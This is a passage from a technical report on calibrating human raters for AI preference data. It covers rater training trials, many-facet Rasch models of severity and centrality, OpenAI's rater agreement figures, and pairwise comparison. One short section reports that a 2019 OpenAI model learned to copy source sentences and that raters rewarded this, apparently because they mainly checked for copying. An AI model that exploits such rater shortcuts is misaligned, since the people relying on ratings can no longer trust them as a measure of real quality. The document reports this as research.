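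Eckes, a language-testing researcher, cites this study and two others, including Lumley and McNamara (1995), as showing that raters still differ in severity after training. Eckes also cites a study in which such differences persisted in groups of raters for three years. Experience does not seem to remove them either. Davis (2014) notes that essay raters reportedly become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, but do not necessarily agree more with other raters.

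McNamara, whom Eckes quotes, advised accepting that raters will still differ in severity after training. Training should make raters consistent enough for a statistical model to describe them, and testers should then compensate for the remaining severity. If Omar always scores two points low, an analyst can estimate that difference and add it back. If he scores three points low on some days and level with everyone else on others, no single correction will work. By this standard, a session succeeds if it makes Omar predictable, even if he remains severe.

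Some training has worked better than this. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of how well trainee doctors teach, found that agreement between raters rose from 0.04 before training to 0.64 afterwards. These figures are intraclass correlations, which are roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in what is being rated. After training, severity accounted for almost none of the variation. But the raters had almost no agreement to begin with, so large gains were possible. They also scored each part of the teaching out of 2, which leaves less room for severity than a seven-point scale.

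The more common view, found in the medical-education *Guidelines* on observing clinical skills, is that training can reduce differences between observers but not eliminate them. Observers notice different things in the same encounter and judge them by different criteria, often ones picked up from their own experience.

### What makes raters more accurate

Researchers who study job appraisal usually measure how close a rater's scores are to reference scores, rather than how well raters agree with each other. They call this closeness "accuracy", although the reference scores, like gold answers, are themselves judgments.

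*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) sorts training into four kinds. Rater error training warns raters about common faults such as leniency. Performance dimension training explains the criteria, and behavioral observation training teaches raters to notice and remember relevant behavior. In frame-of-reference training, raters practice on examples of different quality and discuss why each deserves its score. This is the closest of the four to a calibration session.

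Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated that work with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The improvement depended on how researchers measured accuracy. One of the largest gains was on Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the reference scores. A correlation ignores any constant difference, so Omar would get a perfect result even though his scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 are each two points below the reference scores of 3, 4, 5 and 7. Training can therefore produce a large gain on this measure without changing how severe raters are.

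Showing raters the standard may work better than warning them about errors. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped workers. Accuracy training made raters more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo, the tendency to let one general impression affect every criterion, but it did not improve accuracy or reduce leniency. People who received both kinds were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone. Raters warned about leniency may just learn to give lower scores, whatever the quality of the work.

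Training can also raise agreement between raters without making them more accurate. In the experiment on practice and feedback, the part of the training that taught people the standard had this effect, leaving them no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. A company that tracked only agreement would have judged that part successful.

Medical schools have run some of the more careful trials, and their results are less encouraging. The table compares trained examiners with those who had little or no training. The trial with surgeons comes from *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, and Thampy and colleagues summarize the other four.

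| Raters | Training | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 medical examiners | Up to 2.5 hours of explanation, video and discussion | 2 months later | No significant gain in agreement |
| 21 physicians | 90-minute workshop with four videos | 4 days later | No measurable gain in accuracy; trained raters were stricter |
| 47 surgeons | Frame-of-reference training | At first and after a delay | No significant gain in reliability or validity |
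| 36 physical therapists | Two 90-minute online discussions | Immediately and 1 month later | More accurate both times |
| 171 examiners at 12 medical schools | 35 minutes with two videos, reference scores and discussion | Immediately | No significant gain overall; more accurate on borderline performances |

Most of these trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Among the surgeons, for instance, reliability tended to be better with training, but the uncertainty was wide. In the largest and most informative trial, training did little for the group as a whole, but it helped with borderline performances and brought unusual examiners closer to the rest. The physical therapists who were already accurate gained nothing. A company with limited training time should probably spend it on close cases and on raters who are far from the others, rather than have everyone practice obvious cases.

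Training sometimes makes the whole group stricter. In one study that Thampy and colleagues reviewed, untrained examiners gave higher marks than trained ones. In another, examiners who had attended a three-hour workshop failed more students, and their scores varied more. The stricter scores could have been more accurate, but the first study did not compare them with a reference. If a company trains its raters halfway through a project, their scores may fall and make the model appear to have become worse.

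It is unclear how long any benefit lasts. The longest-lasting gain in the trials above held for one month, while other groups showed no gain after four days or two months. Because the trials also differed in training and raters, we can't tell whether those groups forgot what they had learned or never learned it. Longer courses were not consistently better than short ones.

### OpenAI's raters from 2019 to 2022

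OpenAI's early work shows what can happen when raters and researchers never properly compare their standards. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) obtained their labels through the data company Scale AI, which they gave written instructions and the judged examples mentioned earlier. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters, then tested a larger group of freelancers on questions where those raters agreed. The freelancers therefore had to match Scale's trusted raters, and Scale only occasionally checked quality against the researchers' own answers.

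Raters chose the best of four texts, so two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater only 38%. When choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, a researcher and a rater agreed 44% of the time. (The paper's main text instead gives the agreement between researchers and raters as 46% for summaries and 38% for stories, but those figures match the rates between two raters in its detailed table.) The samples were small, but the raters seem to have shared a standard for summaries that differed from the researchers'.

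The trained model's summaries offer a clue to that standard. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, and raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that raters could work quickly by mainly checking for copying, since copied sentences are usually accurate. They concluded that the raters had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

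For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with the raters. They defined the goal as summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments", so agreement with the researchers was a fair test of success. New raters did paid practice on a shared set of comparisons, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading the original post and comparing two summaries, raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This helped them notice ambiguous wording they might have missed after reading the post.

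Researchers and raters now agreed 77% of the time on a set of Reddit summaries, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These rates look much higher than those of 2019, but raters were now choosing between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement each pair of people covered:

| Who is compared, on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
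|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 17% | 54% |

Researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, but raters now agreed with researchers much more often. The 2020 raters agreed with researchers about as often (77%) as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The difference is smaller than its margin of error, so it does not show that raters applied the researchers' standard better than the researchers did.

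Training probably explains some of the increase in agreement, but OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, any of which could also have raised it. It recruited from more suppliers, collected labels in large batches so that it had time to check them, built its own rating website and fired the weakest raters. The summaries also came from different models.

The agreement rates from InstructGPT are even harder to interpret. OpenAI screened the raters who produced the training data, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without screening, produced no training data and agreed 77.3% of the time. A reader could conclude that screening and training are useless or even harmful.

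The comparison cannot show that. OpenAI said the second group was unscreened but did not say it was untrained, so both groups may have received the same training. It also did not assign people to the groups at random. Agreement depends heavily on the pairs being compared. On the Reddit project, it ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best raters on the easiest, so a slightly easier set of pairs could explain the whole gap. Screening might even lower agreement for a good reason, because raters chosen to recognize sensitive speech about different groups of people may notice different problems and so choose different responses.

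To isolate the effect of training, a company would have to train a randomly chosen half of one pool of raters and give everyone the same pairs. It could then compare both halves' ratings with the reference answers and with users' choices. No company appears to have published such a trial for preference raters.

### Can agreement make labels less valid?

Critics of essay examinations have long worried that training makes raters agree on the wrong thing. In 1984 the writing researcher Davida Charney argued that testing programs get high agreement by training raters to set aside their own ways of reading, and that those raters may then rely on features everyone can judge alike, such as length or spelling. In 1994 the assessment researcher Pamela Moss argued that disagreement between well-informed readers can be useful, because discussing it may reveal more about an essay than two matching scores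 would.

The usual reply is that unreliable ratings cannot be valid for any purpose. If Omar gives the same response a 2 in the morning and a 6 in the afternoon, his scores cannot reveal what tenants want or what the company's policy requires. Classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of testing, makes this precise:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{standard}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

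Here r_observed is the correlation between raters' scores and whatever the company wants to measure, such as how useful tenants find a response, and r_standard is what that correlation would be if the raters' scores had no random error. The formula assumes that the company has measured the tenants' views without error. Since r_standard cannot be greater than 1, the reliability of 0.04 among the untrained raters of trainee doctors' teaching would limit r_observed to 0.2. Their reliability of 0.64 after training would raise that limit to 0.8.

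This is a good argument for training raters who barely agree. But reliability sets only an upper limit, and training can also change r_standard. In an invented example, untrained raters have a reliability of 0.36 and a standard that correlates 0.85 with tenants' views, so their scores correlate 0.51 with those views. Calibration raises reliability to 0.81 but moves the raters towards a guideline author's standard, which correlates only 0.50 with tenants' views. The raters now agree far more, but the correlation between their scores and tenants' views falls to 0.45.

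The company could have averaged more raters' ratings, which would have improved reliability without changing the standard the raters applied. If their errors are independent, the average of four untrained raters has a reliability of 0.69, and its correlation with tenants' views rises to 0.71. In practice, Stiennon and colleagues raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the majority choice of three raters. They still usually collected one label per comparison, because extra labels on the same pair would have left them with fewer pairs.

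Training can help when every rater misses the same error, such as a wrong legal deadline in the tenant's letter, while averaging their scores cannot. It can also correct a rater who has misread a rule. But if raters disagree because tenants themselves disagree, a guideline author can end the disagreement only by choosing a side. The scores raters wrote down before the discussion may then be the only record of how they were divided.

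## Measuring how severe each rater is

Harsh raters often remain harsher than their colleagues after training, so a company that collects scores has to measure the difference before it can correct for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which works only if raters score some of the same responses. It measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters, not to users.

### Why raw averages mislead

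The simplest estimate of severity is a rater's average score. Omar averaged 2.75 on the four landlord responses and Ines averaged 4.75, so Omar looks two points harsher. That comparison is fair because both scored the same responses. In a working pipeline, raters usually score different ones. If Omar gets difficult legal questions that the language model answers badly, his average will be low even if his standards are ordinary. Assigning responses at random helps, because differences in quality tend to even out over hundreds of responses. But an individual response still gets a lower score if it goes to Omar.

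A rater's average score can be a misleading measure of severity because it also depends on the quality of the essays the rater read. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Eckes, analyzes 307 essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained raters scored them on three criteria, using four levels coded from 2 to 5. Rater 14 averaged 3.45 and Rater 10 averaged 3.48, so they look equally strict. After adjusting for which essays each had read, Eckes estimated that Rater 14 would give an average essay 3.15 and Rater 10 would give it 3.94. Their raw averages were close because Rater 14, who marked severely, had read better essays than Rater 10, who marked generously.

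Adding a fixed number of points to a harsh rater's scores is also a poor correction. Suppose Omar usually scores two points below Ines. If he gives a response 6 out of 7, adding two points makes 8, which is off the scale. If Ines gives a terrible response a 1, Omar can't score it two points lower. The Rasch model avoids this problem by correcting the odds of each score rather than the score itself.

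### The model term by term

John Linacre set out the many-facet Rasch model in 1989, building on work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It says that

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k .$$

On the left, P_nijk is the probability that response n gets category k on criterion i from rater j, and the probability below it is for the next category down. The left side is therefore the log-odds of, say, a 5 rather than a 4. Four terms on the right determine it:

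- θ (theta) is the quality of the response.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion. If raters give high scores for clarity more readily than for completeness, completeness has the higher δ.
- ρ (rho) is the severity of the rater.
- τ (tau) is the threshold between two neighboring categories. If raters save 7 for perfect responses, the step from 6 to 7 has a high threshold.

All four are in logits, so an analyst can compare them directly. A one-logit increase in severity has the same effect on a score as a one-logit drop in quality.

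Suppose raters mark a response "inadequate" or "adequate", and δ and τ are zero. If a response of quality 1.0 goes to a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of "adequate" are 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. If the same response goes to a severe rater with a severity of +1.0, the log-odds are 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the probability falls to 0.50.

If the lenient rater judges a worse response, with a quality of −0.5, the log-odds are −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0. The probability is again 0.50, the same as when the severe rater judges the good response. Nobody could tell from the verdicts alone which of the two situations produced them.

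On a longer scale, the probability of a category depends on all the steps that lead up to it:

$$P_{nijk} \propto \exp\left(\sum_{v \le k} (\theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_v)\right),$$

where the sum for the lowest category is zero. Take four categories with thresholds at −2, 0 and +2, a response of quality 1.0 and a rater of zero severity. The three steps have log-odds of 3, 1 and −1, so the running totals for the four categories are 0, 3, 4 and 3. Their exponentials are about 1, 20, 55 and 20, and dividing each by their sum gives the middle row of this table.

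| Severity of rater | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 | Scores 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | under 1% | 12% | 54% | 33% | 3.2 |
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 3.0 |
| +1.0 | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 2.5 |

The response would average 3.2 from the lenient rater and 2.5 from the severe one. Its fair average is 3.0, the score expected from a rater of average severity. Fair averages let a company report corrected results on the original scale to people unfamiliar with logits.

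### Linking the raters

Rater severity can be separated from response quality only if raters judge some of the same responses. When two raters judge the same response, its quality is the same for both, so the difference between their log-odds equals the difference between their severities.

Suppose Ines and Omar judge the same 200 responses adequate or inadequate, and disagree about 50 of them. Ines passes 40 of the 50 and Omar passes the other 10. Under the model, the odds that Ines is the one who passes a disputed response are e raised to the power ρ_Omar − ρ_Ines. These odds don't depend on the quality of the response, so the analyst can compare the two raters without knowing it. The natural logarithm of 40/10 is 1.39, so Omar is about 1.4 logits more severe than Ines.

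Two raters can also be compared through a third. If Ines and Omar scored some of the same responses, and Omar and Ruth scored some others, the model can place all three on one scale. This fails if the pool splits into groups with no responses in common. Adding one logit to the severity of everyone in one group and to the quality of everything they scored would then leave every probability the same, so an analyst could not tell from the data whether that group was harsh or had received poor responses.

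Scoring everything twice does not prevent this if the same people always work together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, but they also say that repeated ratings are not enough without overlap between groups. Creating that overlap can take little extra scoring. Two raters scored each German essay, and one additional rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Those 34 essays ensured that all 18 raters were on one scale.

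The model estimates severity more precisely for raters who have given more scores. It put the harshest German rater at 2.40 logits based on only 60 scores, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 logits. The margin was about 0.3 logits for the rater with the most scores, 204.

### Where zero lies

The model contains only differences, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Eckes set the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero, and made the thresholds sum to zero. Quality was free to take any value.

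A severity of zero describes the average rater in the pool. If every rater at a company is stricter than its users, the model will still label some of those raters lenient.

Raters in the same pool can differ widely in severity even after training. The most severe and most lenient German raters were 4.64 logits apart, nearly a third of the examinees' range of ability.

### Checking whether a rater is predictable

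A severity estimate is useful only if the rater's severity is consistent. To check this, software takes the difference between each actual score and the score the model predicts, squares it and divides by the variance the model predicts. In the earlier example, where the lenient rater should pass the response 82% of the time, the result is 0.22 if the rater passes it and 4.48 if the rater fails it. A rater who passes 82% of such responses will average 1.

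An average well above 1 means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts. An average well below 1 means the scores vary too little, perhaps because the rater favors one or two categories. *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021) describes two versions of this statistic. Outfit is the plain average, and it is very sensitive to surprising scores on responses that should have been easy to judge. Infit gives more weight to scores that carry more statistical information, typically those on responses close to the rater's severity level.

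The harshest German rater had an infit of 0.93, close to 1, so this rater was severe but predictable, which is what McNamara hoped training would achieve. A company could safely correct such scores. If Omar's severity changed from day to day, his infit would be high.

Raters can fit well and still judge poorly. If they all reward long answers, for example, long answers will get high estimates of quality and every rater will fit well.

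### What the model assumes

Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, which documents the widely used program Facets, describes each rater as "an independent expert" rather than a "scoring machine". The model therefore counts two matching scores as two pieces of evidence. If Ines and Omar discussed the response before scoring it, their scores are closer to one piece of evidence, and the estimate of the response's quality will look more precise than it is. A company should therefore use the scores raters recorded before any discussion.

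The model also assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. If accurate answers are often unfriendly, a combined score for accuracy and warmth may not measure either.

A third assumption is that a rater is equally severe towards every response. But Omar might be strict about legal questions and easygoing about recipes. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that raters were more likely to find elements of hate speech in comments that targeted a group they belonged to. An analyst can add a term for each combination of rater and topic, but each extra term needs more data. Severity can also change over time, which the basic model ignores.

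Finally, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent. Generalized models drop this assumption by giving each rater a multiplier, φ (phi). In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \phi_j\,(\theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k).$$

Suppose two raters both have zero severity and judge a response of quality 1.0. The rater with φ = 2 passes it 88% of the time, and the rater with φ = 0.5 passes it 62% of the time. For a response of quality −1.0, the figures are 12% and 38%. The first rater separates good responses from bad ones much more sharply, so the model gives that rater's scores more weight.

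Supporters of the Rasch approach think this gives up too much. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, rejected models with a comparable multiplier for each question because they blur the separation between the questions and the things being measured. The same happens with raters. If the less consistent rater has a severity of +0.5, half a logit harsher than the other, that rater still passes the poor response 32% of the time, compared with 12% for the other. Which rater is stricter therefore depends on the response, whereas in the standard model a more severe rater is less likely to pass any given response.

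Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, similarly hold that poor fit in Rasch measurement is information about the questions, the raters or the quality being measured, and that analysts should not remove it by changing the model. The opposing view is that raters differ in several ways at once. *A generalized many-facet Rasch model* warns that ignoring severity, consistency or a restricted range of scores will make the estimates less accurate.

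A company that wants the most accurate estimates from labels it already has, with hundreds of scores per rater, has good reason to use a generalized model. With 60 scores per rater, it will do better with the standard model and a check on fit. The generalized model also has a drawback for preference data. A rater whose idea of quality differs from everyone else's will look inconsistent, so the multiplier will reduce that rater's influence even if many users share the same view.

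### Measuring centrality

Severity alone does not fully describe how Ruth rates. She gave the four landlord responses 4, 5, 5 and 5. Analysts can measure centrality by giving each rater their own thresholds, replacing τ_k with τ_jk, and checking how widely those thresholds are spaced.

A rater whose thresholds are widely spaced uses the middle of the scale heavily. Suppose the scale has three categories and a response is two logits above the rater's severity. If the thresholds are at −1 and +1, the rater gives it the top category 72% of the time and the middle one 27% of the time. If they are at −3 and +3, the rater gives it the top category 27% of the time and the middle one 73% of the time. With the wider spacing, only the best responses are likely to get the top category, and only the worst are likely to get the bottom one.

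Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contradict themselves about this relationship. They first write that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have closely spaced thresholds, which is backwards. They then write that a large standard deviation among a rater's thresholds indicates centrality, which agrees with Eckes and Jin's explanation, given above. They use the correct statement to interpret their results, so the error does not affect their findings.

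Another measure is the correlation between a rater's expected scores and how far the actual scores fall above or below them. A central rater scores good responses too low and poor ones too high, so this correlation is negative. If we use the reference scores of 3, 4, 5 and 7 in place of the expected scores, Ruth's gaps are +1, +1, 0 and −2, and the correlation is −0.97. Omar's gaps are all −2, which shows severity without centrality. Eckes and Jin cite a simulation in which this correlation detected central raters better than fit statistics or the spread of thresholds.

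Central raters often have low infit, but so do some raters with other habits. Jin and Eckes (2022) concluded from real speaking-test data that infit is unsuitable for identifying centrality.

These measures identify central raters but don't correct their scores. Eckes and Jin tested a model that does both by multiplying the shared thresholds by a number for each rater. A number above 1 spreads the thresholds apart, which fits a central rater like Ruth, and a number below 1 fits a rater who prefers the extremes. In two sets of writing-test data, correcting for centrality as well as severity changed the examinees' rankings.

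### Rater effects in OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied these methods to data from OpenAI's summarization project. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The data contain 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. One of the other sources was human writers, and another was a method that copied the first three sentences of each article.

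Many summaries had only one rater, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on the 371 that had at least two. They used quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and which penalizes large disagreements most. Kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for accuracy. These figures understate how closely the raters agreed. Two raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was high because most raters gave so many 7s.

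The Rasch estimates give more information about individual raters than kappa can. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 stood out for also strongly favoring the middle of the rating scale, with very widely spaced thresholds for many of the systems.

Correcting for differences between raters changed which systems ranked highest. By raw averages, T5, which was trained on human-written news summaries, ranked first. Another model trained on such summaries came second, and a model OpenAI had trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two human-feedback models ranked above every other system, including the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute this to harsh, central raters such as Rater 10, who had lowered the larger human-feedback model's scores. They conclude that a company relying on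 raw averages might choose the wrong system.

The finding about Rater 10 is better supported than the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 systems. Within each model, they compared Rater 10 with other people who had scored the same system, and the same pattern kept appearing. The ranking compares quality estimates across these models, each of which has its own zero point.

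Suppose two systems both have a true quality of 1.0. The first system's raters have an average severity of +1.0, and the second's have an average severity of −0.5. If the analyst sets average severity to zero in each model, the first system's estimated quality is 0 and the second's is 1.5. This corrects for differences in severity within each group of raters, but not between the two groups. If the analyst instead sets average quality to zero in each model, both systems get the same estimated quality.

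Separate scales must be linked before their values can be compared. Sachdeva and Boudol linked two scales by shifting one until a question that appeared on both had the same difficulty. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no such step and do not say how they set the zero point.

Severity explains the change in ranking only if the mix of raters differed between systems, and in that case the separate scales are hard to compare. If most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, the scales' zero points are probably close together, but a harsh rater would then have lowered every system's raw average by a similar amount, so severity could not explain much of the change.

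Some of the reordering has a cause other than rater effects. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler statistical model with no terms for raters, the larger human-feedback model had already risen from third place to second, so that shift must have come from converting scores to logits or from other features of the simpler model. The data are also thin. The model with rater terms must estimate six thresholds per rater from an average of about 22 ratings for each combination of rater and system.

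A better analysis would put all 6,312 ratings into one model, with a single severity for each rater and a separate quality for each summary, then average the qualities by system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried one model with an added term for the system, but it "was not estimable". A likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one system, so raising the system's term and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Averaging afterwards avoids this problem because it doesn't require a system term. They describe their results as a proof of concept, and the ranking should be read that way.

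### Thousands of raters who disagree

The same model works on a much larger scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, a later version of Kennedy and colleagues' 2020 paper, applies it to 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people hired through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater answered up to ten questions about a comment, from whether its tone was negative to whether it called for genocide. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a "severe" rater here is one who needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful.

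Two raters on a crowdsourcing site would not normally rate the same comments, so Kennedy and colleagues assigned comments in a way that made raters overlap. Each rater received 26 comments, of which 20 were ordinary comments meant to go to four raters each and six came from a small shared set. According to the 2020 version, this connected all the raters in a single network, with no two points more than six steps apart. Each comment in the shared set received between 500 and 1,200 ratings.

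The estimated difficulties were sensible. The question about tone was the easiest to score highly on, at −2.62 logits, and the one about genocide was the hardest, at 3.11. Each threshold should be higher than the one before, and checking this helped the researchers find that raters could not use five levels of agreement consistently for a question like the one about genocide. They reduced that question to two levels.

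Reliability was 94% for both the comments' scores and the raters' severities. For severity, a high value is evidence that raters differ, because it means that nearly all the variation in the estimates came from real differences between people.

Sachdeva and colleagues measured how well the raters agreed on the same data using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Agreement was low, with values below 0.5 for all ten questions. Many AI teams would take that as a sign of bad data.

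The German test shows that raters can have low agreement and still measure well. Raters 13 and 3 gave the same final level to only 5 of the 21 essays they shared, and Rater 13 was stricter on the other 16. Their severities were 2.09 and −2.01, so the model predicts this disagreement, and both sets of scores still contain useful information about which essays were better. Raters 13 and 16 agreed on 12 of 20 essays, but partly because both were harsh, with Rater 16's severity at 2.40. Keeping the pair with the higher agreement would have meant keeping two of the strictest raters in the pool.

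This defense of disagreement applies only to differences the model can describe. If two raters disagree because one values a ready-made letter and the other values caution, they have different ideas of quality. A severity term cannot account for that, so the disagreement will appear as poor model fit.

The 94% for comments is also probably too high. The model treats one person's ten answers about a comment as ten separate pieces of evidence, although the rater's general impression may affect them all. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model allowing for this would give a more accurate figure. They also chose comments from across the whole range, from supportive to violent, which makes comments easier to tell apart. Their main results exclude raters whose infit was below 0.37 or above 1.9, as well as those who missed obvious targets, rushed or failed other checks. In the earlier version,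 this left 7,619 of the original 11,143 raters.

Kennedy and colleagues call severity "survey interpretation bias" in the earlier version and the rater's "perspective" in the later one. Both versions use the same equation, which removes severity from the comment's score. This is right for a company that wants its own policy applied evenly. But if the raters serve as a sample of tenants, their strictness is part of what the company set out to learn, and it should keep the individual severities alongside the corrected scores.

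## What pairwise comparison removes and what it leaves

A company can avoid estimating severity by asking one rater to choose between two responses, because a harsh rater is equally harsh towards both. The choice still depends on what the rater values, which the guidelines can change.

### Why severity cancels

Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, proved this result, and Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, works through it for British school examinations. Suppose a rater forms an impression, D, of each response. The impression is the response's quality, r, minus the rater's severity, ρ, plus a random error, e:

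$$D_A = r_A - \rho + e_A, \qquad D_B = r_B - \rho + e_B.$$

The rater chooses A if D_A is larger than D_B, so only the difference matters:

$$D_A - D_B = (r_A - r_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

Rater severity cancels out in a pairwise comparison. Under the usual assumption about the errors, the probability of choosing A is σ(r_A − r_B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If A is one logit better than B, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 and a severe rater with a severity of +1.0 both choose A 73% of the time. If the same two raters instead pass or fail a single response of quality 1.0, the lenient one passes it 82% of the time and the severe one 50%.

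Andrich describes severity as "eliminated experimentally", meaning that the design of the task removes it, so analysts don't have to estimate it. Ines and Omar's severities cancel even if they judge none of the same responses.

Pairwise comparison also removes some differences in how people use a scale. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied 1,394 people who had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100, some of whom spread their scores more widely than others. Raj gave each person an offset and a multiplier that converted a reward model's output into that person's scores. This reduced the error in predicting new scores by 8.58%. It didn't change how often the model picked the preferred response, which stayed at 68.34% of pairs, because adding a constant to two numbers, or multiplying both by the same positive number, can't change which is larger.

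*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds absolute judgments of single responses to the pairwise data, because a choice between two responses doesn't show whether either is good. Those judgments can set the level of the rewards, but they depend on how severe the rater is.

### When a rater's personal standard returns

Severity cancels only if the same person judges both responses. If a company builds a pair from two raters' scores, the difference between their impressions contains both severities:

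$$D_A - D_B = (r_A - r_B) - (\rho_1 - \rho_2) + (e_A - e_B).$$

Suppose response A is one logit better than response B, but Omar scores A and Ines scores B. Omar is about 1.4 logits more severe than Ines, so A's lead of 1.0 becomes a deficit of 0.4, and A wins 40% of the time instead of 73%. If Omar scores both, his severity cancels out of the difference between his scores, unless he reaches the end of the scale.

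Absolute verdicts such as "both are bad" depend on severity even when one rater sees both responses, because the rater has to compare each response with a personal standard. If the responses have quality 1 and 0 and the rater's errors on them are independent, the lenient rater from the earlier example fails both 7% of the time and the severe rater fails both 37% of the time, although the two raters are equally likely to prefer A. On Chatbot Arena, absolute verdicts changed while the rankings stayed stable.

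A rater's judgment of whether either response is valid can determine which pairs reach the reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) let raters of NVIDIA's human preference dataset answer "Neither response is valid" and excluded those answers. Under that rule, a severe rater contributes fewer labels on weak responses than a lenient one.

When raters can call a tie, severity still cancels, but raters differ in how large a difference they need before they name a winner. Suppose again that A is one logit better. A rater who calls a tie when the two impressions are within half a logit will choose A 62% of the time, choose B 18% and call a tie 20%. If the rater needs a gap of two logits, the figures are 27%, 5% and 68%. Bramley notes that if the tie category is wide enough, a study is almost certain to find no differences. The British studies he reviews therefore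 made judges choose, and some told them to toss a coin if they couldn't decide.

Strength of preference raises a similar problem. A company can turn "slightly better", "better" and "much better" into a margin, m, of 1, 2 or 3 and subtract it inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

If the reward model already scores the chosen response three points higher, a "slightly better" label gives a loss of 0.13 and a "much better" label gives 0.69. If two raters see the same difference in quality, the one who uses stronger labels therefore has more influence on the model. This means centrality affects training again, although a plain choice between two responses would hide it.

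The labels "much better" and "slightly better" do carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. But Wang and colleagues found that adding the margin m did not improve their reward model's overall score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. Multiplying the loss by m raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7, but it also makes one "much better" label count as much as three "slightly better" ones.

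In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) calculate the margin from how evenly a group splits, so it doesn't depend on one rater's choice of words. A five-five split gives a margin of 0, nine to one gives 0.8, and a unanimous vote gives 1. To save money, they used ten judgments from a language model instead of ten people. With human raters, this method would remove differences in how individuals use the scale, but raters who had all learned the same rule from the guidelines would vote unanimously for the response that follows it, producing the largest possible margin.

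### The accuracy and warmth example

Suppose quality has two parts, accuracy and warmth, and everyone agrees on how much of each a response has. Response A scores 2 on accuracy and 0 on warmth, and response B scores 1 on accuracy and 2 on warmth. Under the guidelines, accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and warmth 0.2, while users would weight them 0.4 and 0.6.

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Total with guideline weights | Total with user weights |
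|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

A scores higher under the guidelines, but users prefer B. If Omar follows the guidelines but takes two points off every score, his totals are −0.4 for A and −0.8 for B, so he still prefers A. Lenient raters who follow the guidelines also prefer A. A wins whenever accuracy gets more than two-thirds of the total weight.

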